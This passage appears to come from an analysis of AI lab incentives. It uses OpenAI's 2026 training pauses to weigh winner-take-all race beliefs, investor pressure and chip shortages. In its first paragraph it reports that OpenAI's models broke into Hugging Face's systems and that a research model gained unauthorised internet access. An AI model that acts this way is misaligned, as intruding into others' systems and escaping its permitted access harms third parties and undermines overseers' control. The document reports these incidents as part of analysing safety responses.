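In August 2026 OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. According to Constantin, it did so because its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July and because, after tests on August 7, it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its safety rules. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

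A lab that expected to lose everything by finishing second should be very reluctant to stop while its rivals continue. OpenAI stopped even though Anthropic, a main rival, did not. Anthropic said in August that it had no need to slow down. This counts against the idea that OpenAI's leaders care only about winning the race, but not strongly against the idea that they believe it is winner-take-all, because the pauses were short. In the worked example, a delay of 25 days, the combined length of the two pauses, lowers a lab's chances in a winner-take-all race by about 7 percent. A lab could accept that to avoid a disaster that might harm it far more.

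The pauses are just as hard to explain if investors and revenue decide everything, since the August pause delayed models that OpenAI was preparing to sell. The company may have thought that it would lose more customers from another break-in than from a delay. The most useful test in the table requires a joint slowdown, and neither pause was one.

Pauses in training could provide a small test of whether chips are the main constraint, because they free compute for other work. During its pause in August, OpenAI used some of the time for smaller training jobs and safeguard evaluations. Its computing records for those weeks would show whether researchers outside language models also got more chips. If they did, and lost them again when training resumed, a shortage of chips was probably holding them back. If OpenAI refused their requests even while chips were idle, it must have had another reason.
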